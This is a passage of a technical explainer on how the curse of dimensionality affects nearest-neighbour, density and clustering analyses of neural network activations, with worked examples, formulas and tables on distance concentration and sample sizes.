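# Whether the curse of dimensionality limits nearest-neighbour and density-based analysis of neural network activations

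## What do nearest-neighbour and density-based analyses of activations measure?

Nearest-neighbour and density-based analyses treat data as points in space and draw conclusions from how close together the points lie. Researchers apply them to neural network activations to see how a network organises its inputs, such as whether pictures of dogs end up near each other or whether sentences fall into groups that nobody labelled. The activations lie in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where many methods that work well in two or three dimensions fail. These failures are known as the curse of dimensionality. How much they affect findings about neural networks depends on what the points are and what each method computes from them.

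### From a network to a cloud of points

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, define the activation vector of an input at a given layer as the list of numbers that the layer outputs for that input. Their layers had 1,024 neurons, so each vector gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, one of their image datasets, become 60,000 points in that space. Newer networks have wider layers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the vectors of the DINO family of image models grew from about 1,500 coordinates in the second version to 4,096 in the third.

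A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every layer produces a vector for each token, so researchers must also decide which vectors to use as points. Those who want one point per text usually keep the vector of the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it, so only the last one draws on the whole text. Schulte and Rügamer fed 10,000 passages from a Wikipedia-based collection to three language models and extracted vectors layer by layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token of a question, because the model produces its answer from there. *Less is More* (2025) instead treats tokens in context as points. It samples sequences from a body of text, removes duplicates and then samples N vectors from what remains.

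The cloud of points being analysed depends on which activations are included. If every token contributes a point, a common word such as "the" can contribute thousands, each from a slightly different context, and the nearest neighbours of one "the" may well be other instances of "the". A finding about this kind of cloud may not hold for one built from a different selection of activations.

### Two measures of closeness

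Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For two vectors a and b with n coordinates it is

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2 + \dots + (a_n-b_n)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends only on their directions. It is computed as $a\cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, where $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

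The link between the two measures comes from multiplying out the square:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b.$$

If an analyst first normalises the vectors by dividing each by its own length, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A higher cosine then always means a shorter distance, so both measures rank every point's neighbours identically. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point to this equivalence in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, their study of neighbours in language models. Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine can therefore change the neighbours only if the vectors differ in length.

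With vectors of unequal length the two measures can disagree badly. Take seven activation vectors from an imaginary layer with only two neurons:

| Point | Coordinates | Two nearest neighbours | Distance to the second | Density, with E = 1 | Distance to the nearest denser point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | B, D | 10.0 | 0.16 | 30.0 |
| B | (20, 10) | A, C | 11.0 | 0.13 | 10.0 |
| C | (21, 21) | B, D | 11.0 | 0.13 | 15.6 |
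| D | (10, 20) | A, C | 11.0 | 0.13 | 10.0 |
| E | (40, 10) | F, G | 4.0 | 1.00 | none is denser |
| F | (43, 10) | E, G | 5.0 | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| G | (40, 14) | E, F | 5.0 | 0.64 | 4.0 |

A, B, C and D form a rough square, and E, F and G form a small triangle well to its right. The table uses Euclidean distance. By cosine similarity, A's nearest neighbour is C, because the two point in exactly the same direction, even though C is the corner of the square farthest from A. B's three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are G, E and F, all in the triangle.

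### Four analyses of the same seven points

**Nearest neighbours.** The analyst picks a number k and lists the k points closest to each point. With k = 2, every point's neighbours are in its own group. With k = 3, E's list also includes B, 20 units away, because E's group has only two other points. The choice of k, or of a radius, sets the neighbourhood scale, which is how far from a point the analysis reaches.

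Researchers use lists of nearest neighbours to find out which inputs a network represents similarly, and they compare these lists between layers. *DADApy* (Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, 2022), which describes a software package for such analyses, defines the neighbourhood overlap of two layers as the average fraction of its k nearest neighbours that a point keeps from one layer to the other. The overlap ranges from 0, when no point keeps any neighbours, to 1, when every point keeps them all. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) tracks which points are neighbours through the layers of networks trained on protein sequences and on images, to find the layers that best represent the meaning of the data.

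Neighbour lists depend only on the order of the distances, so multiplying every distance by ten, or squaring it, would not change them.

**Density estimation.** Here the sizes of the distances matter as well. The standard nearest-neighbour estimate of the density at a point is

$$\rho = \frac{k}{N\,V},$$

where N is the number of points in the data set and V is the volume of the ball that reaches out to the kth neighbour. In the plane this "volume" is the area of a disc, π times the squared distance. For E, with k = 2, the second neighbour lies 4 units away, and for A it lies 10 units away. The ratio of their densities is therefore (10/4)², so the estimate makes the region around E 6.25 times as dense as the region around A.

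The exponent 2 in that calculation is the number of dimensions. If the same two distances, 4 and 10, came from data in ten dimensions, the ratio would be 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500. An analyst must therefore supply a dimension to estimate a density, and the estimate depends steeply on it. Glielmo and colleagues also describe a refinement that chooses k separately for each point, extending the neighbourhood only while the density within it stays roughly constant.

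Researchers hope to learn from a density estimate which inputs are typical for a network and which are unusual. Glielmo and colleagues mention using density estimates to measure how well a training set represents the data later used to test the model.

**Clustering by density.** Density-peak clustering builds one cluster around each peak, or local maximum, of the estimated density. The analyst estimates the density at every point, then computes each point's distance to the nearest denser point. Cluster centres should have high density and lie far from any denser point. Every remaining point then joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour.

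In the example, E is clearly a centre, but A is less clear. It lies 30 units from the nearest denser point, about twice the next largest distance in the table, but it is less dense than F and G, which are not centres, so someone has to decide that A counts as one. Glielmo and colleagues call this arbitrariness an obvious source of errors and describe a later version of the method that begins by treating every local maximum of density as a peak. It then compares the height of each peak with the saddle, the highest pass leading to a neighbouring peak. It merges the two peaks if the logarithms of the peak and saddle densities differ by less than a threshold, which the user still sets, typically at 1 to 5 times the combined estimated error.

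This is attractive for studying networks because researchers do not have to specify in advance which groups to look for, or how many. If the peaks are real, they show categories that the network itself has formed.

The fourth analysis, **persistent homology**, measures shape. The analyst joins any two points closer than some distance r and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. As r grows from zero, the analyst records which pieces, loops and (in three or more dimensions) enclosed voids appear and disappear.

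At r = 0 the example consists of seven separate pieces. E joins F at 3, and G joins them at 4. A connects to B and D at 10, and C connects to B and D at 11.0, which closes a loop around the empty middle of the square. The loop lasts until r reaches 14.1, the distance from B to D, when a diagonal splits the square into two triangles and both fill in. The square and the triangle EFG remain separate pieces until 20, when B joins E.

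A second loop, through B, E, G and C, appears at about 20.2 and is gone by 20.4. Researchers usually trust features that persist over a long range of r and treat brief ones like this as noise. How long a feature must persist to be trusted is a statistical question, and seven points are too few to answer it. A researcher who found a lasting loop in activations might conclude that the network represents something cyclic, such as the hour of the day.

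### The curse, and the paper in the room

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" in 1957 while working on dynamic programming, a method for solving optimisation problems step by step. He used it to describe how quickly exhaustive search becomes impractical as dimensions are added. A grid with ten points along each side has 100 points in two dimensions, ten billion in ten and 10²⁰ in twenty. The phrase is now applied to other problems too, and in data analysis it covers two distinct claims.

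One claim is that distances lose contrast as the number of dimensions grows. Under known mathematical conditions, the gap between a point's distances to its nearest and farthest neighbours becomes small relative to the distances themselves. In the example, E's nearest neighbour is 3 units away and its farthest is about 32. If those distances were 31 and 32, E would still have a nearest neighbour, but Nielsen and colleagues point out that a little noise would probably be enough to make another point the nearest.

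The other claim is that the number of samples needed to have one near every location in a space grows exponentially with the dimension. This follows from Bellman's grid, which applies to data as much as to search. At ten steps per side, a space of 4,096 dimensions would need 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ samples. The claim applies directly to density estimates, which need several samples close to each location of interest.

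Neither claim implies the other. If points form two tight groups that are far apart, near and far points remain easy to tell apart in any number of dimensions, but estimating the density inside each group can still require an impractically large sample.

Neither claim specifies which dimension matters, and the standard defence of these analyses relies on that omission. A sheet of paper loosely curled in a room has an ambient dimension of 3, because it takes three numbers to give the position of a speck on the paper relative to the walls. Its intrinsic dimension is 2, because two numbers, measured along the edges of the paper, are enough to locate any speck on it. For activations, the ambient dimension is the number of neurons in the layer, while the intrinsic dimension is a property of the data and has to be estimated.

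Glielmo and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the minimum number of coordinates that describe the data without significant loss of information. Schulte and Rügamer use a sharper definition, the pointwise dimension:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around the point x, and μ gives the share of the data inside it. The formula measures how fast that share grows with the radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the share by 2 to the power d. The share doubles along a thread, so d = 1. It grows fourfold on a sheet, where d = 2, and eightfold in a solid block, where d = 3.

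The formula takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but in practice the radius can't shrink that far with finitely many points. Each estimate therefore applies to a particular neighbourhood scale and can change with that scale. In the curled sheet, a ball larger than the gap between two turns includes paper from both, and the paper looks three-dimensional within a ball smaller than its thickness. Glielmo and colleagues give the example of a spiral, which is one-dimensional at short range and two-dimensional at longer range.

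The manifold hypothesis generalises the example of the sheet of paper. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue of a surface, and *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) describes the hypothesis as the view that "high dimensional data tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold". Its examples include images of a solid object under changing light and camera position, where physical laws restrict which combinations of pixels can occur. *Manifold learning* (2023), a survey of methods for recovering such surfaces, defines the hypothesis more formally: the data come from a probability distribution supported on, or close to, a manifold of dimension d inside a space of dimension D. The dimension d need not increase with D. In an example from *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021), a family of images varies with a single parameter and so forms a curve. Raising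 the resolution adds pixels, which increases D, but d remains 1.

If activations behave this way, the exponent in a density estimate could be 10 for a layer with 4,096 neurons. Glielmo and colleagues build their density estimator on that assumption and measure volumes within the manifold instead of in the full space. They write that nothing useful could be extracted from data that filled the whole space evenly, but that this never happens in practice. Schulte and Rügamer are more cautious. They write that many researchers credit the manifold hypothesis with part of deep learning's success, but that its validity is still debated. Judging each of the four analyses therefore requires knowing whether the ambient or the intrinsic dimension governs its errors, and whether that dimension is small for the activations of real networks.

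## What happens to distances as the number of dimensions grows?

All four analyses start from the distances between points, which become nearly equal when the points have many independent coordinates. For example, if each coordinate independently follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, the distance between two random points in three dimensions averages 2.26 with a standard deviation of 0.95, so some pairs are several times as far apart as others. In 4,096 dimensions, the distance averages 90.5 with a standard deviation of about 1, and nearly every pair is between 87 and 94 units apart.

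The difference between two points in a single coordinate has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up n independent coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 2n and variance 8n, so the mean grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only as √n. The distance itself is then about √(2n), and its standard deviation approaches 1. This standard deviation is almost the same in 4,096 dimensions as in three, but as a share of the average distance it falls from 42% to 1.1%.

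### Which data concentrate

In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition for this effect that does not require independent coordinates. Let D be the distance between a random query point and a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any positive constant. Suppose that

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(D^p)}{(E[D^p])^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty.$$

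Then, for any ε > 0, the probability that

$$D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}$$

tends to 1, where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the query's distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. The fraction in the condition is the relative variance.

The proof divides $D^p$ by its mean, so that the scaled value averages 1. If the variance of this scaled value goes to zero as m grows, the value is close to 1 with near certainty. Because the number of points stays fixed, the scaled values for all the points are close to 1 at once, including the smallest and the largest, so the ratio of those two goes to 1. The argument doesn't use coordinates, so m could label any sequence of distance distributions.

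Data with independent, identically distributed coordinates meet the condition. So do data in which each coordinate equals a fresh random number plus half the previous coordinate, even though every coordinate then correlates with every other. The condition fails if all coordinates are copies of a single number, because the points then lie on a diagonal line and finding a neighbour is a one-dimensional problem, however many copies there are.

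Because a limit doesn't show how many dimensions it takes for distances to become nearly equal, Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a million points and 1,000 queries. With one uniformly distributed coordinate, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. At 10 dimensions that ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and at 20 it was 4. The chain of correlated coordinates behaved almost exactly like the independent ones. Points generated from only two random numbers behaved like two-dimensional data, even when spread over as many as 100 coordinates.

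The effect is an example of a wider phenomenon called concentration of measure. Pestov (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes*, explains that in a typical high-dimensional space, any set that holds half the probability comes within a small distance ε of almost all the rest. For strings of d bits, with distance measured as the share of bits that differ, at most exp(−2ε²d) of the probability lies farther than ε from such a set. With 4,096 bits and ε = 0.05, that is roughly one part in a billion. For any query point, half of all points lie below the median distance to the query and half above. Almost every point is within ε of both halves, so its distance to the query is within ε of the median.

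Beyer's theorem shows that neighbours lose their contrast if the relative variance goes to zero, but not whether they keep it otherwise. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán proved the converse, that the relative variance must go to zero if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to 1. Their proof assumes a sample large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to fall between its smallest and largest observed values. Under that assumption, a relative variance that stays above zero guarantees some contrast in any number of dimensions.

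Durrant and Kabán also explain that the relative variance stays above zero, and distances keep their contrast, when a large share of all coordinate pairs vary together. The numerator of the relative variance is a sum of covariances over all m² pairs of coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, only the m pairings of a coordinate with itself contribute, so the relative variance shrinks like 1/m. It also shrinks toward zero for the chain, because each coordinate there correlates appreciably only with a few close by.

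### The participation ratio

For Gaussian data this becomes an exact formula. The covariance matrix records how every pair of coordinates varies together, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Rotating the axes to line up with those directions changes no distances. Along direction i, the difference between two random points has variance 2λᵢ, so its square has mean 2λᵢ and variance 8λᵢ². The directions are independent, so the means and variances add:

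$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(D^2)}{(E[D^2])^2} = \frac{8\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(2\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

PR is the participation ratio, a count of the linear directions that carry the variance. It equals 50 if 50 directions share the variance equally and the others have none. The formula does not include the ambient dimension, although PR cannot exceed it.

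| Gaussian cloud | Participation ratio | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 independent coordinates | 3 | 2.26 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 4,096 coordinates, same total variance as the row below, in 50 equal directions | 50 | 90.1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 4,096 independent coordinates | 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

The formula also shows that a limit theorem may reveal little about a particular data set. One of Beyer's examples has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem applies because the participation ratio grows without bound, but the ratio grows only as the square of the logarithm of the dimension. It is 48 at 4,096 coordinates and reaches 100 only at about 200,000.

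At the other extreme, Durrant and Kabán generated data from hidden factors, added noise to every coordinate, and let the number of factors grow with the number of coordinates. Distances didn't concentrate, although one might expect adding factors to have that effect. Because the coefficients were all positive, each factor moved all the coordinates the same way, and a single shared direction accounted for most of the variance. By the formula above, the participation ratio of such data is near 1.8, however many factors there are.

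Real activations are not Gaussian, so 2/PR is only a benchmark for them. The 2 becomes 1.4 for independent uniform coordinates and 1 for independent fair bits.

The participation ratio also differs from the intrinsic dimension, which weakens the usual defence. Beyer and colleagues point out that the corners of an m-dimensional cube are isolated points, with a fractal dimension of zero, but are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. A smooth curve can behave just as badly. For example, a point's position t on a circle can determine 4,096 coordinates: cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to 2,048t. The resulting curve is a one-dimensional manifold, but its participation ratio is 4,096, and the squared distance between two random points on it has a relative variance of 1/4,096, less than for the Gaussian cloud.

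With 100 samples from this curve, a point's nearest neighbour is usually about as far away as any other point. With 10,000 samples, the nearest neighbour is typically less than 20 units away, while the average distance is 64. A low intrinsic dimension helps only when the samples are dense enough to reveal it. For density estimates, the number of samples required rises much more steeply with the dimension.

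### Relative contrast

Relative variance describes the whole distribution of distances, whereas a nearest neighbour comes from its lower edge. He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, proposed a more direct measure. They call it relative contrast:

$$C_r = \frac{D_{\text{mean}}}{D_{\min}},$$

the average distance from a query to a random point, divided by the average distance from a query to its nearest neighbour. A value near 1 means that the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a point picked at random.

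In his paper, Pestov drew 10,000 points uniformly from a 50-dimensional cube. The average distance between points was 2.87 and the median distance to a nearest neighbour was 1.97, which gives a relative contrast of about 1.46.

He and colleagues derive an approximation for independent coordinates. The nearest of n points should sit about where a fraction 1/n of the distance distribution lies below it, and if that distribution is roughly Gaussian then

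$$C_r \approx \left[\,1 + \sigma'\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \Phi(-1/\sigma')\right)\right]^{-1/p},$$

where σ′² is the relative variance of $D^p$, p is now the exponent of the distance measure (2 for Euclidean distance) and Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. For Pestov's cube it gives 1.63, which is too optimistic. The formula does capture the effect of sample size: contrast rises with n, and rises without limit, but in high dimensions so slowly that adding data barely helps.

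Their measurements on four collections of 95,000 image descriptors are more telling than the formula. For each they also counted the principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) needed to retain 85% of the variance:

| Data | Coordinates | Components for 85% of variance | Measured relative contrast (Euclidean) | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words image vectors | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.87 |
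| GIST descriptors | 384 | 71 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| SIFT descriptors | 128 | 40 | 4.23 | 3.94 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 | 8.10 |

The number of coordinates predicts contrast poorly in these collections. Vectors with 10,000 coordinates have nearly the same contrast as vectors with 384, and the colour histograms have the highest contrast despite having more than ten times as many coordinates as the SIFT descriptors. The number of components ranks the four collections correctly by contrast, but four data sets is a small sample, and the prediction for the colour histograms is far off.

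Clouds with equal participation ratios can also have different contrasts. With 10,000 points in the cloud that spreads its variance over 50 equal directions, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 62 units away and the average point 90, a contrast of about 1.45. If instead one direction has variance 671 and the other 4,095 have variance 1, the participation ratio is again 50. But the 4,095 small variances together add a similar amount to the distance between every pair of points, so the nearest neighbour is about 88 units away and the average point 97, a contrast of only 1.1. An analyst who wants to know whether nearest neighbours stand out should therefore measure relative contrast as well as the participation ratio. Hubs, the points that appear in far more neighbour lists than others, need a separate measurement because neither measure reveals them.

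### Changing the distance measure

Euclidean distance belongs to a family of measures,

$$D_p(a,b) = \left(\sum_i |a_i-b_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with p = 2 for Euclidean distance and p = 1 for city-block distance. A large p gives more weight to the coordinates in which two points differ most. In 2001 Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim examined how the choice of p affects concentration, and their work drew attention to fractional measures, with p below 1. He and colleagues confirmed in their own simulations that these give the highest contrast for vectors with few zeros.

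The gain is real, but it is a constant factor. For independent, identically distributed coordinates, He and colleagues quote a result of François, Wertz and Verleysen from 2007: the standard deviation of the distance, relative to its mean, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\mu_p},$$

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ in one coordinate. The factor 1/√d is there for every p. With uniform coordinates the rest of the expression is 0.59 for p = 2, 0.71 for p = 1 and 0.83 for p = 0.5. Moving from Euclidean distance to p = 0.5 thus buys about as much relative spread as halving the number of coordinates, so 4,096 coordinates would behave like roughly 2,100. That's welcome, but 2,100 is still a large number.

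Experiments also show that lowering p in the ℓp distance has a limited effect on concentration. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, found that p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 delayed concentration up to about 1,000 dimensions but did not prevent it beyond that. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, found that a lower p and a larger sample each help only a little.

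Cosine similarity has the same problem. Peng and colleagues prove that it converges to a constant as the number of dimensions grows, if the coordinates are independent and uniform. When the coordinates range symmetrically around zero, the constant is zero, so almost all pairs of vectors are nearly at right angles. When they range from −1 to 3, the vectors share a nonzero mean, and the cosine of almost every pair approaches 3/7.

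### Small differences can carry a lot of information

So far "contrast" has meant the ratio between distances. Neighbour lists depend only on the order of the distances, which can be right even when the ratios are close to 1.

If we split the earlier cloud with 4,096 independent coordinates into two equal groups and shift one group by a vector of length δ, the average squared distance between members of different groups rises from 8,192 to 8,192 + δ². The standard deviation of a squared distance is 181, so a shift with δ² = 181, or δ ≈ 13.5, moves the typical between-group distance by one standard deviation, from 90.5 to 91.5. If the shift is spread evenly over the coordinates, it moves each one by 0.21 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any single neuron. But along the line that joins the two group means, the groups are 13.5 standard deviations apart and hardly overlap.

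Nearest neighbours recover most of the group structure in this data set. A random member of a point's own group is closer to it than a random member of the other group about 79% of the time. With 1,000 points in each group, the single nearest neighbour comes from the point's own group about 98% of the time, because nearest neighbours come from the far lower tail of the distance distribution, where a shift of one standard deviation matters much more. An analyst who looked only at the ratio of average to nearest distance, about 1.04, would have judged the data set unsuitable for nearest-neighbour analysis.

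However, only noise determines which member of a point's own group is nearest to it. Beyer and colleagues made the same point when they discussed exceptions to their theorem. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them, it is still meaningful in high dimensions to ask for the whole cluster, but not for the single nearest point within it. They add that if the query lies outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster suffers from the same concentration of distances as choosing the nearest point.

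Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, turned this into a general theory. They treat each observed point as a true position plus noise, and call distances meaningful if the observed neighbours match the true ones. Suppose x and y have the same true position, z lies a true distance δ away, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d coordinates. In high dimensions their formula for the probability that x still appears closer to y than to z reduces to

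$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{12d + 8\delta^2}}\right).$$

This formula gives the 79%. If extra coordinates add only noise, so that δ² stays at 181 while d rises from 4,096 to a million, the probability drops to 52%, barely better than chance.

More generally, Vandaele and colleagues prove that neighbours become random if the difference between the squared true distances grows more slowly than √d, and correct with near certainty if it grows faster. The neighbours can therefore be right even when true distances grow much more slowly than the distance contributed by noise, which is proportional to √d.

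Vandaele and colleagues tested the theorem by letting the true separation grow at different rates, in up to 10,000 dimensions and with 5,000 draws of noise. Relative contrast (the gap between the largest and smallest distances, divided by the smallest) went to zero at every rate except the fastest. In some of those cases the probability of picking the correct neighbour went to 1, and in others it went to one half, with the change occurring at the threshold given by the theorem. They also drew 25 points from each of two balls in 10,000 dimensions and added noise. Spectral clustering, which groups points by their pairwise similarities, recovered the two groups perfectly above the same threshold and did increasingly badly below it.

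This shows that neighbours can be meaningful even when all distances are nearly equal, but not that they always are. The theorem assumes noise that is independent across coordinates and points, and Vandaele and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions are hard to check in practice because nobody observes the true positions. A network without random components also produces the same activation vector every time it receives the same input, so "noise" in its activations can only mean variation that the analyst has decided is irrelevant. The same neighbours might therefore be reliable for telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cars but close to random for telling one breed from another.

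### Does Isolation Kernel break the curse?

Ting and Zhu claim that Isolation Kernel, a similarity measure, is "provably free from the curse of dimensionality". It draws ψ points at random from the data and assigns every location in space to the nearest of them, which divides the space into ψ cells. It repeats this t times with new draws. The similarity of two points is the fraction of the t divisions in which they share a cell.

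Their central theorem shows that two random points land in the same cell in all t divisions with probability at most 1/ψᵗ. This is practically zero for large t, so the measure can tell the two points apart, but so can their raw coordinates. The theorem also holds for pure noise, which has no correct neighbours, so it can't establish that the measure finds the right ones. Isolation Kernel still builds its cells from distances. It uses only which sampled point is nearest, so, like ordinary neighbour lists, it is protected from shrinking distance ratios. But if noise has changed which point is nearest, the cells will be wrong too.

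Across ten data sets, the method raised the average precision of retrieving five neighbours from 0.77 with Euclidean distance to 0.84. Most of the improvement came from a few data sets, such as the News20 text collection, where precision rose from 0.63 to 0.88. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, precision stayed at 0.93. Density-peak clustering improved more, from an average score of 0.19 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement with the labels, although these are the best scores each method achieved after tuning.

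Two of the ten data sets are artificial and make the cause easier to see. In one, two groups of points occupy separate 5,000-dimensional subspaces that meet only at the origin. The average squared distance is 10,000 both within a group and between the groups, so Euclidean distance does little to distinguish them. Density-peak clustering scored 0.01 with Euclidean distance and 0.68 with Isolation Kernel. In the other, two well-separated Gaussian groups share the same 10,000 dimensions, and Euclidean distance scored a perfect 1.00 in both retrieval and clustering.

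## How many samples does a density estimate need, and which dimension counts?

Density estimates are more fragile than neighbour lists. They raise each distance to the power of the dimension, which magnifies small errors, and they need far more samples as the dimension grows.

### Two estimators and their errors

Written out for d dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimate is

$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\,r_k^{\,d}},$$

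where $r_k$ is the distance from x to its kth nearest neighbour and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Instead of fixing k, the kernel density estimator fixes the size of the neighbourhood and counts the points inside it:

$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right).$$

The $X_i$ are the data points, the kernel K is usually a bell-shaped function, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes the estimate as a sum of bumps, one on each data point. A very small h leaves only spikes at the data points, and a very large h hides all detail, real or spurious.

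Choosing h means trading one error against another. The neighbourhood of x contains a random number of points, on average proportional to $Nh^d$, and the fluctuation in that number gives the estimate a variance proportional to $1/(Nh^d)$. A larger h reduces the variance but adds bias, because the estimator then averages over a region where the density isn't constant. On a straight slope, the excess on one side cancels the deficit on the other. Curvature does not cancel, and it leaves a bias proportional to h². The mean squared error is therefore roughly

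$$A\,h^4 + \frac{B}{N h^d},$$

where A depends on the curvature of the density and B on its height. The best bandwidth is proportional to $N^{-1/(4+d)}$, and with it the error shrinks like

$$N^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

Chen (2025), in *Lecture 6: Density Estimation*, works through the one-dimensional case, where the squared error of a density estimate from $N$ samples falls as $N^{-4/5}$. The squared error of an ordinary average falls slightly faster, as $N^{-1}$, so doubling the samples halves it. Halving the squared error of a density estimate in $d$ dimensions takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as many samples, which is 2.4 times as many in one dimension, 64 in 20, and more than 10³⁰⁸ in 4,096.

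No estimator can avoid this without stronger assumptions. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that functions of a given smoothness have a best possible worst-case convergence rate. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) restate his theorem in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* and apply it to 10,000 samples. Ignoring constant factors, that many samples are enough for a typical error of 0.1 in at most four dimensions.

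Smoother densities can be estimated at a faster rate. In lecture notes on density estimation, Balakrishnan (2016) gives the optimal rate for a density with β derivatives as $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which reduces to the formula above when β = 2. A density with as many derivatives as dimensions would allow a rate of $N^{-2/3}$ in any dimension. To achieve this, an analyst needs kernels that take negative values in places and some reason to believe that the density of activations is that smooth. The estimators that researchers usually apply to activations are not designed to exploit this extra smoothness.

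### Sample sizes

Rates leave out the constants, so worked cases are more informative. The most quoted figures come from Silverman's table: 4 points in one dimension, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. They answer a narrow question. The true density is a standard Gaussian, the kernel is Gaussian too, and the aim is to estimate the density at the centre with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. For this case the error has an exact formula,

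$$\left[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right]^2 + \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(h^2(2+h^2)\right)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right],$$

and choosing the best h for each d reproduces all three figures.

Two other calculations make different assumptions. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, calculates how many points are needed in higher dimensions to match the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension if the constants stay the same. Balakrishnan assumes only that the density has a bounded slope (β = 1) and sets a target squared error of 0.1, again leaving out the constants.

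| Dimension | Centre of a Gaussian (Silverman) | Equivalent of 100 points in one dimension | Bounded slope only (Balakrishnan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 32 |
| 2 | 19 | 251 | 100 |
| 5 | 768 | 3,981 | 3,162 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 63,096 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 398,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 19 trillion | 4 billion | 100 billion |

The entries for 20 dimensions, and the middle entry for ten, come from extending the same formulas. The columns differ by a factor of several thousand at 20 dimensions, so no single number is a reliable requirement. But in every column, a few thousand points are easily enough for five dimensions, and ten dimensions take about a million. Schulte and Rügamer's 10,000 passages would meet Silverman's standard in up to six dimensions.

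That standard is also lax, because a relative squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of 32%. In ten dimensions, most of that error is bias. The kernel flattens the peak, so the best kernel estimate is about 28% too low on average.

Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, thought statisticians had been too pessimistic about such figures. They showed that substantially fewer samples are needed if one measures absolute error instead of squared error, and gave an example of a kernel estimate in ten dimensions. They also suggested that the curse has as much to do with a lack of full rank as with sparseness. That is, the data often do not vary in all the directions the coordinates allow. This second point matters more for activations, because changing the error measure does not make density estimation feasible in 4,096 dimensions.

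### How far the estimator has to reach

If the density is constant across the ball containing the k nearest neighbours, the density estimate has a relative error of about 1/√k in any number of dimensions, or 10% for k = 100. But in higher dimensions, the ball needs a much larger radius to contain k neighbours.

Suppose a million points fill a ball evenly and x is at the centre. The nearest 100 points occupy one ten-thousandth of the volume, so in $d$ dimensions they extend to a fraction $(1/10{,}000)^{1/d}$ of the ball's radius. This fraction is 1% in two dimensions, 40% in ten, 63% in 20 and 99.8% in 4,096. Even in 20 dimensions, a density estimate from these 100 points averages over most of the width of the data, so it is not local.

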